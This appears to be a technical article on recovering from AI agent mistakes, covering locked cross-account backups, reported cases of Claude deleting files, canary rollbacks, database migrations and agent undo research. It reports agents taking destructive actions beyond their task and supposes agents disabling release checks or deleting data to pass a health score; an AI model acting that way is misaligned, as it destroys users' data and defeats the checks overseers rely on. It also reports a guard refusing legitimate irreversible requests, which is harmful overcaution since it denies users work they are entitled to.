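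It is better to re-encrypt the second copy with a key that belongs to the backup account. On RDS, AWS does not let customers share a snapshot with another account if the snapshot is encrypted with the default key that AWS manages, so the company should encrypt the database with its own key from the start. Changing the key later requires copying a snapshot under the new key and restoring the database from that copy.

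### A design for one production database

The shop from the earlier examples has a 4 TB database and takes 300 orders an hour. Its agents work in the production account, where RDS keeps automated backups for point-in-time recovery. The shop can recover from most mistakes with those backups, but it also wants another copy in case an agent deletes both the database and its backups.

The shop opens a second AWS account, gives two employees access to it and keeps its credentials off any machine that runs an agent. The account contains one vault and its own encryption key. The employees test the vault lock in governance mode for a few weeks, then switch to compliance mode with a three-day grace period, and check the LockDate on the fourth day.

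A job in the production account can push copies to the vault, or a job in the backup account can pull them. Pulling leaves production with no access to the vault, but the backup account needs a credential that can read all of production's data. AWS Backup pushes copies between accounts, and the vault's access policy can allow production to add copies but not delete them. An agent that gained control of the push job could fill the vault with useless backups but couldn't remove the good ones. The vault's maximum retention limits how long the shop would have to pay for the useless ones.

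If the backup schedule belongs to the production account, an agent with administrator rights there can stop it. AWS lets a company define backup schedules for its whole organisation from the management account, and these can't be edited from the production account. The shop uses this method and also sets an alarm in the backup account, where nobody in production can silence it. The alarm goes off when the newest copy is more than 26 hours old, whether the cause is a missing tag, a failed job or a deliberate change.

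**Retention.** The shop starts from the slowest kind of damage that it expects to notice. An accountant took 45 days to find the wrong invoices. The shop allows another seven days to investigate and begin a restore. It plans to keep weekly copies for the long term, so the last good one may already be up to seven days old when the damage begins:

retention ≥ time to notice + time to act + gap between copies = 45 + 7 + 7 = 59 days

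The shop keeps one copy a week for 60 days and the other daily copies for 14 days. It sets the vault's minimum retention to 14 days and its maximum to 60.

**Data loss.** With daily copies, the shop could lose up to about 24 hours of data, or 7,200 orders, compared with about 50,000 orders if it made only weekly copies. It accepts a longer RPO here than for ordinary mistakes because it will use this vault only when everything in the production account is gone.

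The vault holds about 20 copies at a time, and its cost depends on how the service stores them. If each is a full copy, they take up 80 TB, and the shop pays $8,000 a month at an illustrative price of $0.10 per GB per month. If the service stores only the blocks that changed since the previous copy, and 50 GB change each day, the copies take up at most about 7 TB and cost about $700 a month. The storage method depends on the type of database and sometimes on the encryption keys, so the shop should check which applies before it makes the lock permanent. Nobody can delete a locked copy early, so if someone accidentally adds a 40 TB test database to the schedule, a single weekly copy costs about $8,000 over the 60 days it is kept.

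A small company might reasonably decide that this is too much and instead export its most important tables every night to a locked S3 bucket in a second account. This would cost a few dollars a month for a database of a few gigabytes, but restoring from exports takes more work, and anything outside those tables would be lost.

### The 3-2-1 rule

The usual advice on backups, the 3-2-1 rule, is older than cloud computing. The rule, which the photographer Peter Krogh popularised in the 2000s, recommends three copies of the data on two types of storage, with one copy off site. The extra copies protect against a failed disk, the different types of storage against a fault that affects all disks of one kind, and the off-site copy against fire and theft.

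None of this restricts who can delete the copies. A company with a live database, an automated backup and an export in another region could claim to meet the rule, yet an agent with one administrator's token could delete all three in a minute. At DataTalks.Club, one request removed both the database and its visible snapshots. To assess protection against agent mistakes, it is more useful to count the credentials that can delete the copies than the places where they are stored.

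Backup vendors have extended the 3-2-1 rule to 3-2-1-1-0. The extra 1 is an offline or immutable copy, and the 0 means no errors when someone checks that the backups restore. This comes closer to what a company with agents needs, but an immutable copy in the same account as the original satisfies the extended rule, and that may not be enough if an agent can delete the encryption key and leave the copy unreadable.

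Copying files to an external disk and then unplugging it still works well, because no credential can delete files from a disk that isn't connected. But when someone plugs the disk in for the next backup, an agent running on the computer can erase its files as easily as any others.

### Two deletions on personal computers

People who let agents work on their own files rarely have a second AWS account, but the same two properties determine what they can recover. On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude published the exchange on X. He later recovered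 all the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* from the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history and says Claude could not reach it. Dropbox keeps a folder on the computer identical to one online, so it normally copies a deletion within seconds, as a database replica would. The version history is separate from the synced files, and on personal plans it keeps deleted files for 30 days.

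Cross also notes that nobody has disclosed which interface gave Claude access to the files, so the claim about what it could reach is an inference, though a plausible one if Claude could only edit files on the computer. An agent controlling a web browser in which Baude was logged in to Dropbox could have opened the list of deleted files and removed them permanently. The history was therefore isolated from an agent limited to local files, but it was not immutable. It was sufficient because Baude noticed the loss when he came back from lunch.

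A developer who posted on Reddit in September 2026 had no such history. The developer was using Claude Code on a Windows computer to repair software that analyses past prices of stock options. The agent's task was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes, without touching the original. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed the junctions instead of removing them, and deleted the files they led to, which were the live project.

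The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds, or more than 500 files a second, so the developer had no realistic chance of stopping it halfway. These figures come from the developer's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

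The project had a version history, but Git, the tool most programmers use to record changes to their code, keeps that history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script deleted files there too. Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that Git's index survived without the stored contents, so Git could still list thousands of files but couldn't restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

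It is unknown whether the developer got the files back. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the Git history unrecoverable. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software and shadow copies, which are snapshots that Windows can make of a disk, but none of the news reports describes the result. Baude could use a documented restore function, while the developer depended on whether Windows had kept anything recoverable. The two cases therefore show a difference in recovery options, but not that one set-up led to recovery and the other to permanent loss.

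A remote repository on a service such as GitHub would have given the developer a copy that the script couldn't reach through a junction, though only of work the developer had already committed and uploaded. Coding agents often hold credentials for the remote repository too, and with enough rights they can overwrite its history or delete its branches. The owner can set the service to reject both actions on the main branch. Programmers commonly leave large data files out of Git, so a project built on years of market prices would need a separate backup of the data.

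## Automated rollback of software releases

Agents also write the software that companies release, and a faulty release can harm customers without deleting anything. AI tools wrote 29% of newly submitted code at Google in April 2025 and 69% in March 2026, according to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). A company normally still has the previous version of its software, so it can recover from a faulty release by restoring that version. The harm depends largely on how many requests the faulty version handles before then.

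Progressive delivery limits how many users a faulty release affects by giving a new version to users in stages and checking it at each stage. The most common form is the canary release, in which the new version gets a small share of traffic while the old one handles the rest. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in one of Google's guides to running large services, new code and configuration changes trigger most of the company's incidents.

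### One canary release

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and an agent has rewritten part of it. A typical canary release would go like this:

1. The release tool starts a few servers with the new version and sends them 5% of the traffic.
2. It collects the same metrics from both versions, such as the share of failed requests and the response time.
3. Every minute, it applies a pass rule, for example that the new version must not fail significantly more often than the old one.
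4. If the checks pass, the tool raises the share in steps to 100%, which completes the promotion.
5. If they fail, the tool aborts the release and sends all traffic back to the old version.

At 1,000 requests per second, a new version that receives 5% of traffic for ten minutes handles 30,000 requests. If its error rate is 0.5%, about 150 of them fail, compared with 30 under an old version with an error rate of 0.1%. If the company had released the new version to everyone at once, about 3,000 requests would have failed in the same ten minutes.

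The tool could stop this release much sooner. The canary receives 3,000 requests a minute, so the new version produces about 15 errors a minute, compared with 3 for the old one. At the old version's error rate of 0.1%, 15 or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million minutes.

The pass rule determines whether the tool stops a faulty release. Argo Rollouts and Flagger are open-source tools that run canary releases on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. The example in Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* counts a measurement as failed when fewer than 95% of requests succeed, and the example in Flagger's *How it works* sets the limit at 99%. A new version with a success rate of 99.5% passes both, even if it fails five times as often as the version it replaces. An agent that copies either example to set up a canary would miss this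 fault.

The examples also react slowly. Flagger's example checks the new version once a minute and rolls back after ten failed checks, so a bad version receives traffic for about ten minutes. Argo's example sends 20% of traffic to the new version, raises the share to 40% after ten minutes, and only then starts measuring. It aborts after three failed measurements taken five minutes apart. If a service using Argo's example received 1,000 requests a second, a version that failed every request would fail about 360,000 of them before the rollout aborted.

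### Comparing the new version with the old

A tool that compares the new version of the software with the old one can catch a fault that a fixed limit misses. It has to measure them separately, because combining their traffic dilutes the new version's errors. In Google's example, a canary (the new version, running on a small share of traffic) receives 5% of requests and fails 20% of those, but the error rate for the whole service rises to only 1%.

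Many companies also start a few fresh servers with the old version as a baseline and compare the canary with those. Servers that have been running for days have full caches and settled memory use, so comparing the canary with them could make a healthy new version look bad.

Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, compares the old and new versions of the software using the Mann-Whitney U test. The test ranks the readings from both versions together and checks whether one version's readings tend to be higher, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the tool estimates the typical difference between the versions and calculates a 98% confidence interval around it. It flags the metric only if the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band extending a quarter of the estimate on either side of zero, and the change also exceeds the operator's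 own limit.

For example, if responses typically take 40 milliseconds longer, the band runs from −10 to +10 milliseconds. An interval of 15 to 65 milliseconds is flagged because it lies entirely outside the band, but noisier data might give an interval of 5 to 75, which overlaps the band and is not flagged. Spinnaker's documentation describes a case in which response times rose by 23%, above the operator's limit of 20%, but the canary still passed because the readings varied so much.

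Spinnaker then scores the canary by the share of metrics that passed. A metric the operator marked as critical can fail the release on its own. By default, Spinnaker leaves a metric out of the score if either version has no data for it. Some error counters record nothing until the first error, so a new version could introduce an error that the old one never produced and still pass. The operator can prevent this by configuring Spinnaker to treat missing error counts as zero.

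The food-order company CloudKitchens began with the same test. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that it later added Fisher's exact test for metrics such as the share of failed requests, because this worked better on small samples. For one minute of the earlier example, with a baseline of equal size, the test gives a probability of about 0.4% that two equally reliable versions would split 18 errors with at least 15 on the new one. One minute of traffic is therefore already fairly strong evidence that the new version is less reliable.

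### Faults that a canary misses

A rare fault may not appear during the canary. If one request in 100,000 triggers it, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30,000 canary requests will. After promotion, it would affect about 860 requests a day. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* therefore recommends canary releases for catching obvious failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, but not for subtle differences.

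Small businesses have this problem even with common faults. The shop from the earlier sections takes 300 orders an hour, so a 5% canary would handle two or three orders in ten minutes. A bug that rejects one order in ten would probably go undetected. The shop could run the canary for a day or give it half the traffic, but giving it half the traffic would expose half the shop's customers to any bug.

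Some faults take time or particular conditions to appear. A slow memory leak may take six hours to crash a server, and an error in the monthly invoices appears only when the invoices go out. Google notes that performance problems typically show up under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet time of day can miss them.

Other faults never produce an error. Flagger's two built-in checks measure the success rate and duration of requests, so a page that loads quickly but shows the wrong price passes both. An operator can add checks of business results, such as the average order value. CloudKitchens similarly follows orders through all the services that handle them. In an example from Dauginis and Chen, a developer mistakenly deletes an endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests). The canary then has no metrics for that endpoint, so the tool has nothing to compare.

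### What the tools restore

| Tool | What it restores after a failure | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Argo Rollouts | The previous version of one application, with all its traffic | The version named in Git, other applications and edited settings |
| Flagger | All traffic to the previous version, which keeps its own copies of settings and passwords | The failed version's specification in the cluster |
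| AWS CodeDeploy | The last good version, as a new deployment | Files and other changes that deployment scripts made |

None of these tools restores a database. Argo Rollouts' *FAQ* also says that the tool handles each application separately. If an agent changes a website and the service behind it together, and only the service fails its canary, the website stays on its new version. Argo recommends writing the website and the service so that each works with both the old and new versions of the other.

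CodeDeploy, AWS's tool for installing software on servers, rolls back automatically only if the customer turns this on. AWS's *AutoRollbackConfiguration* (2026) lists three possible triggers: a failed deployment, an alarm, and a request to stop the deployment.

When CodeDeploy rolls back a release, it removes the files it installed and then installs the earlier version, according to AWS's *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy*. It does not reverse anything the deployment's scripts did. If an agent puts a database change in one of those scripts, a rollback restores the old code but leaves the database changed.

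A failed deployment can also destroy files. CodeDeploy can keep files that someone placed directly on a server, such as a certificate, and treat them as part of the installed version. If the next deployment is set to overwrite such files, CodeDeploy deletes them before it installs the new version. If that deployment then fails, the rollback can't restore them.

### Why code rolls back and data does not

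A company can return to old code because each version is a fixed set of files that later releases don't change. But the old and new versions usually share one live database, and customers keep writing to it. Restoring the database to its state before the release, as in point-in-time recovery, would also remove every order placed since then.

This becomes a problem when a release changes the structure of the database. Suppose the shop's agent moves customers' phone numbers from a column in the customer table to a new table, and deletes the column in the same release. The pipeline runs the database change and then starts a 5% canary. The old version, which still handles 95% of traffic, tries to read the deleted column, and those requests fail.

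The canary looks healthier than the old version, so the tool promotes it. Dauginis and Chen report real outages in which a database change had this effect. Promotion would stop the errors about the missing column, but if the new version also loses one order in fifty, the shop has no working version to return to. Aborting the release would send all the traffic to the old version, which needs the missing column. An engineer could add the column again, but it would be empty until someone copied the phone numbers back from the new table or a backup.

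GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* spreads the removal of a database column over three releases. The first adds a rule that makes the application ignore the column, the second deletes the column, and the third removes the rule. GitLab explains that running servers keep a list of columns in memory and can fail if a column is deleted while they still use it. GitLab expanded this explanation after a production incident, according to its *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*.

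Moving data to a new place takes more steps. freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations* recommends the expand-and-contract pattern, in which developers add the new structure, move the application over to it and only then delete the old structure. For the phone numbers, the releases could be:

| Release | Change | Why the previous release still works |
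|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the new table | The old code never uses it |
| 2 | Write numbers to both places, read from the old column, and copy existing numbers across | The old column is complete |
| 3 | Read from the new table, but keep writing to both | The old column is still up to date |
| 4 | Stop using the old column | Release 3 reads from the new table |
| 5 | Delete the old column | Release 4 doesn't use it |

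The shop can go back one release at any point. If it returns from release 2 to release 1, new phone numbers go only into the old column, so the copying job has to run again before release 3. After release 4, the old column starts to fall out of date, so the shop can no longer return safely to release 2.

An agent could write all five releases in an hour, but the shop should run each one long enough for faults to appear before starting the next. An agent told only to "move the phone numbers" may well put everything into one change, so the shop should require a separate release for any command that deletes a column or table.

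### Queued messages, caches and settings

In many applications, the old and new versions share a queue as well as a database. The queue holds work, such as sending confirmation emails, for another program to handle later. If the new version writes these messages in a new format, a rollback may leave thousands of them in the queue that the old version cannot read.

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how Amazon avoids this with two releases. In a change of data format from XML to JSON, the first release lets every server read both formats while still writing XML. The second release switches the servers to writing JSON. If it fails, they return to writing XML and can still read the JSON already written.

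Argo Rollouts' *Best Practices* also warns that canary releases rarely work for programs that process queues unless the programs' source code is changed. A load balancer can limit the new version to 5% of web requests, but a queue worker fetches its own jobs and may take far more than 5% of them.

A shared cache, which stores recent results so that the application doesn't have to recalculate them, can prolong a fault after a rollback. If the new version calculates wrong prices and caches them for 24 hours, the old version may show those prices until the next day. Developers can include the version number in the name of each cached item, so that neither version reads the other's results, or clear the cache as part of the rollback.

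In Kubernetes, settings are usually stored outside the application's code in an object called a ConfigMap, and passwords in one called a Secret. By default, editing either does not start a canary in Argo Rollouts, so an agent's change to a setting can reach every server without a check. Argo suggests adding a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) to the ConfigMap's name, so that each edit creates a new object and starts a release. The deployment tool must also keep the old ConfigMap until the release succeeds, or a rollback may leave the old version without its settings. Flagger, by default, tracks ConfigMaps and Secrets and copies them for the stable version.

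### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of an application on or off while it runs. AWS describes deploying software with a new feature turned off, turning it on later for some or all customers, and turning it off again if it causes problems. Turning the feature off can take seconds because nobody has to reinstall the old version, and the rest of the release stays in place.

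A flag helps only if the developers put the faulty code behind it, and turning it off doesn't correct data that the feature has already written. The old code must also still exist. An agent asked to remove unused code could delete the old checkout page because every customer now uses the new one, and turning off the flag would then no longer bring the old page back.

Turning on a feature flag also changes production, and a single request can expose every customer to an untested feature. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* says Amazon sends flag and settings changes through release pipelines that can detect a bad change and roll it back. An agent's flag changes should go through similar pipelines, although the people on call need a fast way to turn a feature off.

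### Changes that bypass the release process

Automated rollback covers only changes that the release tool detects. Argo Rollouts responds to any change in an application's specification, so an agent that installs a new version directly with kubectl, Kubernetes' command-line tool, still starts a canary. Editing a file on a running server, changing a ConfigMap or sending SQL to the database does not start one. The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were not releases, so there was no previous version for a tool to restore.

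An agent can also disable the checks if its credential covers the release tool. Flagger has a suspend setting that stops new versions from starting a canary, and another that skips the analysis. An agent whose release keeps failing might use either one, or raise the permitted error rate, to finish its task. It is safer for the agent to propose changes in Git and for a pipeline to apply them with credentials the agent doesn't have. A person should approve any change to the canary's rules.

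### Deployment tools that reapply the bad version

Many companies keep the intended state of their systems in Git and use a tool such as Argo CD to make the cluster match it. A rollback by Argo Rollouts doesn't change Git. Suppose an agent updates Git from version 7 to version 8:

1. Argo CD copies the new specification to the cluster.
2. Argo Rollouts starts a canary of version 8, which fails.
3. Argo Rollouts returns all traffic to version 7 and marks the release as "Degraded".
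4. Git and the specification in the cluster both still name version 8, so Argo CD sees no difference and does nothing.

Customers are now back on version 7, but the faulty version 8 is still the official one. Argo Rollouts' *Rollouts Abort* warns that the tool will try version 8 again if the release leaves the aborted state. An agent that sees "Degraded" could assume the service is down and retry the release, exposing customers to the same fault. Even if nobody retries it, the next release will probably contain the faulty code, because other developers' work now builds on it.

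The reliable fix is to reverse the change in Git. A manual change to the cluster may not last, since an operator can set Argo CD to undo any that differ from Git. Argo CD has its own rollback command, but FAUN.dev's course page *Argo CD* shows that the command won't run while automatic synchronisation is on. If an agent turns automatic synchronisation off to use the command, somebody has to turn it on again, or later fixes in Git won't reach production.

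### Evidence on AI-written changes

Studies disagree on whether AI has made releases less reliable, partly because they count different things. Several count reverts, which are code changes that undo earlier ones.

Tran and colleagues followed 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026 and, for those in C++, compared the reliability of AI-written and human-written changes. Google's tools recorded which parts AI had written. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Reviewers also left 1.92 times as many comments on AI-written changes that the author had to resolve before submitting the code, which may explain part of the lower revert rate. The study is observational, and people may give AI different kinds of work than they do themselves.

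*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026, comparing each developer's work before and after adopting AI tools. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, even though the share that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%. But the estimated number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its former level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A company can therefore have more bad changes to reverse even when each change is no riskier. He and colleagues caution that many defects and incidents do not show up as reverts.

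Results also differ between agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (saved code changes) and 1.6% of human ones. For OpenHands, another coding agent, the rate was 34% higher than for people. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that 3.45% of 23,333 agent patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human patches contained changes that could break other software, though such changes may not cause failures in production.

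Surveys of whole organisations give less favourable results. DORA (2025), Google's research programme on software delivery, reported that AI improved output but often reduced stability. The study drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Participants described their own organisations, so the result could reflect how teams feel about AI as well as its actual effects.

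*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a later DORA report, gives much larger numbers, with incidents per pull request up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by about half, yet the post also reports that teams completed more work. The two figures probably come from different samples or averages, and the 242% figure is a poor basis for estimating risk.

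The same post reports a modelled rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, defines this rate as the share of deployments that fail. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that many organisations' rates now swing by three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, concludes that AI amplified these swings but did not create them.

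None of these studies isolates the benefit of automated rollback. The change failure rate is a poor measure of it because a release that fails for two minutes on 5% of traffic can count the same as one that takes down the whole service for an hour.

CloudKitchens says that bad deployments once caused well over 75% of its outages and that manual rollback could take more than an hour. It reports that its canary system blocked more than 1,100 releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by only 28%. Dauginis and Chen, writing for the company, attribute the difference to improvements in the system, but they don't publish its false-alarm rate or say how many of the blocked releases would have caused an outage. In an older account from Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases could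 prevent a quarter of its incidents.

To measure the benefit directly, a large company could let the tool abort bad releases automatically for a random half of its services, have it only alert engineers for the other half, and compare the number of failed requests per bad release.

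## Undo in agent software, and how well agents recover from faults

Release tools can restore old code because every release leaves a fixed version behind, but an agent halfway through a task has no earlier version to return to unless the software that runs it creates one. Some of this software saves copies of the agent's files while the agent works. Other designs record how to reverse each operation, or prepare a follow-up action, such as a refund, for operations that can't be reversed.

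### Returning to a checkpoint

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint, a state that the agent can return to, each time the model is about to choose its next step. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe the process:

1. The software records the agent's context, which is the text the model works from, including its instructions, its earlier outputs and the results of its commands. It also records every change to the files in the working folder.
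2. If the agent concludes that it can't make progress, it asks to rewind. The software lists the checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each one.
3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong and what it could try instead.
4. The software returns the files to their state at that checkpoint. It brings back deleted files, removes new ones and reverses edits.
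5. It cuts the context back to the same point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, 82 software engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a checklist of 5 to 12 requirements that the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program tells it about only the first unmet requirement. The run fails if the same requirement stops the agent five times in a row.

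On MettleBench, agents running GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when they could only carry on from their current state, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The gain was smaller on the existing benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench probably favours rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library that reads astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that could only continue tried to recreate the broken files, but the new files didn't match the originals. Starting the task again brought the files back but discarded the finished repairs, and all 26 such attempts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the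 moment before the command, kept its repairs and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Never rewinds | 62.2% |
| Restores both, but without the note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

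Restoring only the agent's context was worse than never rewinding. The agent no longer remembers commands whose effects are still on the disk, so it works from wrong assumptions about its files. People can cause the same problem by returning a chat with a coding agent to an earlier message without also restoring the project folder.

In the benchmark, a program checked the agents' work against the requirements and reported failures to them. Agents rarely get such feedback in real work. An agent that deletes the wrong table may see no error and so have no reason to rewind.

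AgentRewind restores only the working folder. If that folder had been the mirror alone, AgentRewind would not have recovered the 48,218 live files lost through Windows junctions. The checkpoints also have to be stored out of reach of the agent's commands, which the Git history in that case was not.

Running programs need a different kind of checkpoint because they hold data in memory as well as on disk. If agent software restores a test database's files while the database server is running, the server's memory no longer matches the files. Tools such as CRIU can save a running process and resume it later. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the DeltaBox system extends such tools to agent sandboxes and can efficiently roll back both files and processes. Such a checkpoint covers only the sandbox.

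### Reversing operations one at a time

An agent that repairs a live cloud service can't simply copy the whole service before each step, but it can keep a list of what it did. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, present a system in which separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it and try to fix it. A state machine, which is a fixed set of rules about which step can follow which, organises their work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, summarise how STRATUS handles a failed repair:

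1. The system treats each attempted repair as a transaction, a limited group of actions that it will keep or reverse together, and saves a checkpoint.
2. It adds each action the agents carry out to a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest item first.
3. It measures how severe the problem is, as a single number.
4. If the attempt has made the problem worse, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack. Otherwise the system keeps the changes.

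Chen and colleagues call the rule behind the last step transactional no-regression. It lets the agents try several repairs, because a failed attempt should leave the service no worse than before.

The undo agent has to work backwards because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a new settings file and then points a service to it, the undo agent must first point the service back to the old file. Deleting the new file first would leave the service without any settings.

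*STRATUS* outperformed earlier agents for this kind of work by at least 1.5 times on benchmark suites. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the undo agent contributed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends safety rules that allow agent actions to be rolled back, and cites only STRATUS in support.

A severity score protects only what it measures. Suppose the score counts failed requests, and a corrupted table of unpaid invoices causes most of them. An agent could lower the score by deleting the table, and the system would keep the deletion.

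An undo stack also needs a working inverse for every action. An agent can undo adding two servers by removing them, but it can undo deleting a volume only while the provider keeps the data, as Railway does for 48 hours. An undo stack therefore adds no protection against a permanent deletion.

An inverse operation can be wrong if someone else has changed the same value since the agent did. If an agent raises a limit from 10 to 20 and an engineer then raises it to 30, an undo that writes 10 will erase the engineer's change. The undo program should check that the limit is still 20 and ask a person if it isn't.

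### Compensating actions

When an action can't be erased, a compensating action can sometimes offset it. The idea comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction made up of smaller ones, each with its own compensating transaction.

An online shop's agent might handle an order in this way:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
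| 1 | Reserve the goods | Release the goods |
| 2 | Charge the customer's card | Refund the charge |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If the courier booking fails, the agent refunds the charge and then releases the goods, but this doesn't return everything to how it was. The customer sees a charge and a refund on the bank statement, the shop may still owe a card fee, and another customer may have gone elsewhere because the goods seemed sold out. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, notes the same limit for automated repairs to cloud services. A saga provides compensation, but each step takes effect immediately and other systems can see it.

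SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies the pattern to agents. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order if a later step fails. The agent therefore doesn't have to invent a remedy during a failure. However, a model that misunderstands what an action does may also write the wrong compensation for it, so developers should test each compensating action before relying on it.

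Compensations can also fail. The shop's refund might not go through because the customer has closed the account. Bindschaedler's system records such a failure and alerts an operator instead of trying to compensate for it. Some effects, such as a leaked password, have no compensating action.

### Working out the undo before approving an action

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent carries it out. Kang and colleagues built it for agents that handle customer requests through a fixed set of tools:

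1. A person lists the tools that change data and records how far another tool could reverse each one. The levels range from exact reversal, through partial compensation, to effects that are permanent.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the program reads the current records and searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it.
3. The program gives every step a score from 0 to 1. The lowest score becomes the score for the whole sequence.
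4. If the program finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it refuses the action.

For partial compensation, the score is the list-writer's confidence in the entry multiplied by the share of value that the compensation recovers. If the confidence is 0.95 and a cancellation loses a quarter of the value, the score is

0.95 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.71

and the program refuses the booking. A single permanent step scores zero and makes the whole sequence score zero.

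Kang and colleagues tested six models with and without POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores were higher with POLAR in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 with POLAR, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

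A likely reason is that customers often want something that can't be undone. A program that refuses every such action prevents some mistakes but also blocks legitimate requests, and a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes to prevent. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they can't show whether the refusals prevented enough harm to justify blocking legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation, which might handle legitimate requests better, but they report comparative scores only for the version that refuses.

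The undo sequence is also only a prediction. POLAR checks that the listed steps fit the current records, but it doesn't carry them out, so an error in the list could leave the agent with an undo plan that fails.

### Payments that a restored agent repeats

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint doesn't reverse what it has already asked other companies to do. Suppose an agent is paying a supplier:

1. At 10:00 the software saves a checkpoint. Invoice 881, for $1,200, is unpaid.
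2. At 10:01 the agent asks the bank to pay it, under the reference number A17. The bank makes the payment.
3. The agent's server crashes before the confirmation arrives.
4. The software restores the agent from the 10:00 checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid.
5. The agent asks the bank to pay the invoice and makes up a new reference number, B42. The bank has never seen this number, so it treats the request as a new payment and sends another $1,200.

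The restore worked correctly, but it removed the agent's only record of the first payment, so the agent paid again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that current checkpoint systems allow restored agents to repeat payments in this way. AgentRewind reads the steps from before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating them, but it can't prevent the agent from repeating a step that came after the checkpoint. The agent's note might mention the payment, but the agent can't write one if its server has crashed.

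The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever a program repeats a request. The bank stores the key with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

Agents make these keys harder to use. An ordinary program can save a request and resend it unchanged, but a language model writes the request afresh. As Wang and colleagues point out, the new version may differ in wording or form, so a key that a program calculates from the text may no longer match. It is safer for ordinary code to build the key from something fixed, such as the invoice number, and to save it before sending the request. The code should store the key where a restore will not rewind it.

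The key also has to distinguish a repeated request from a new one. If the shop's code builds refund keys from the customer's name and the amount, a customer owed two $50 refunds will receive only one.

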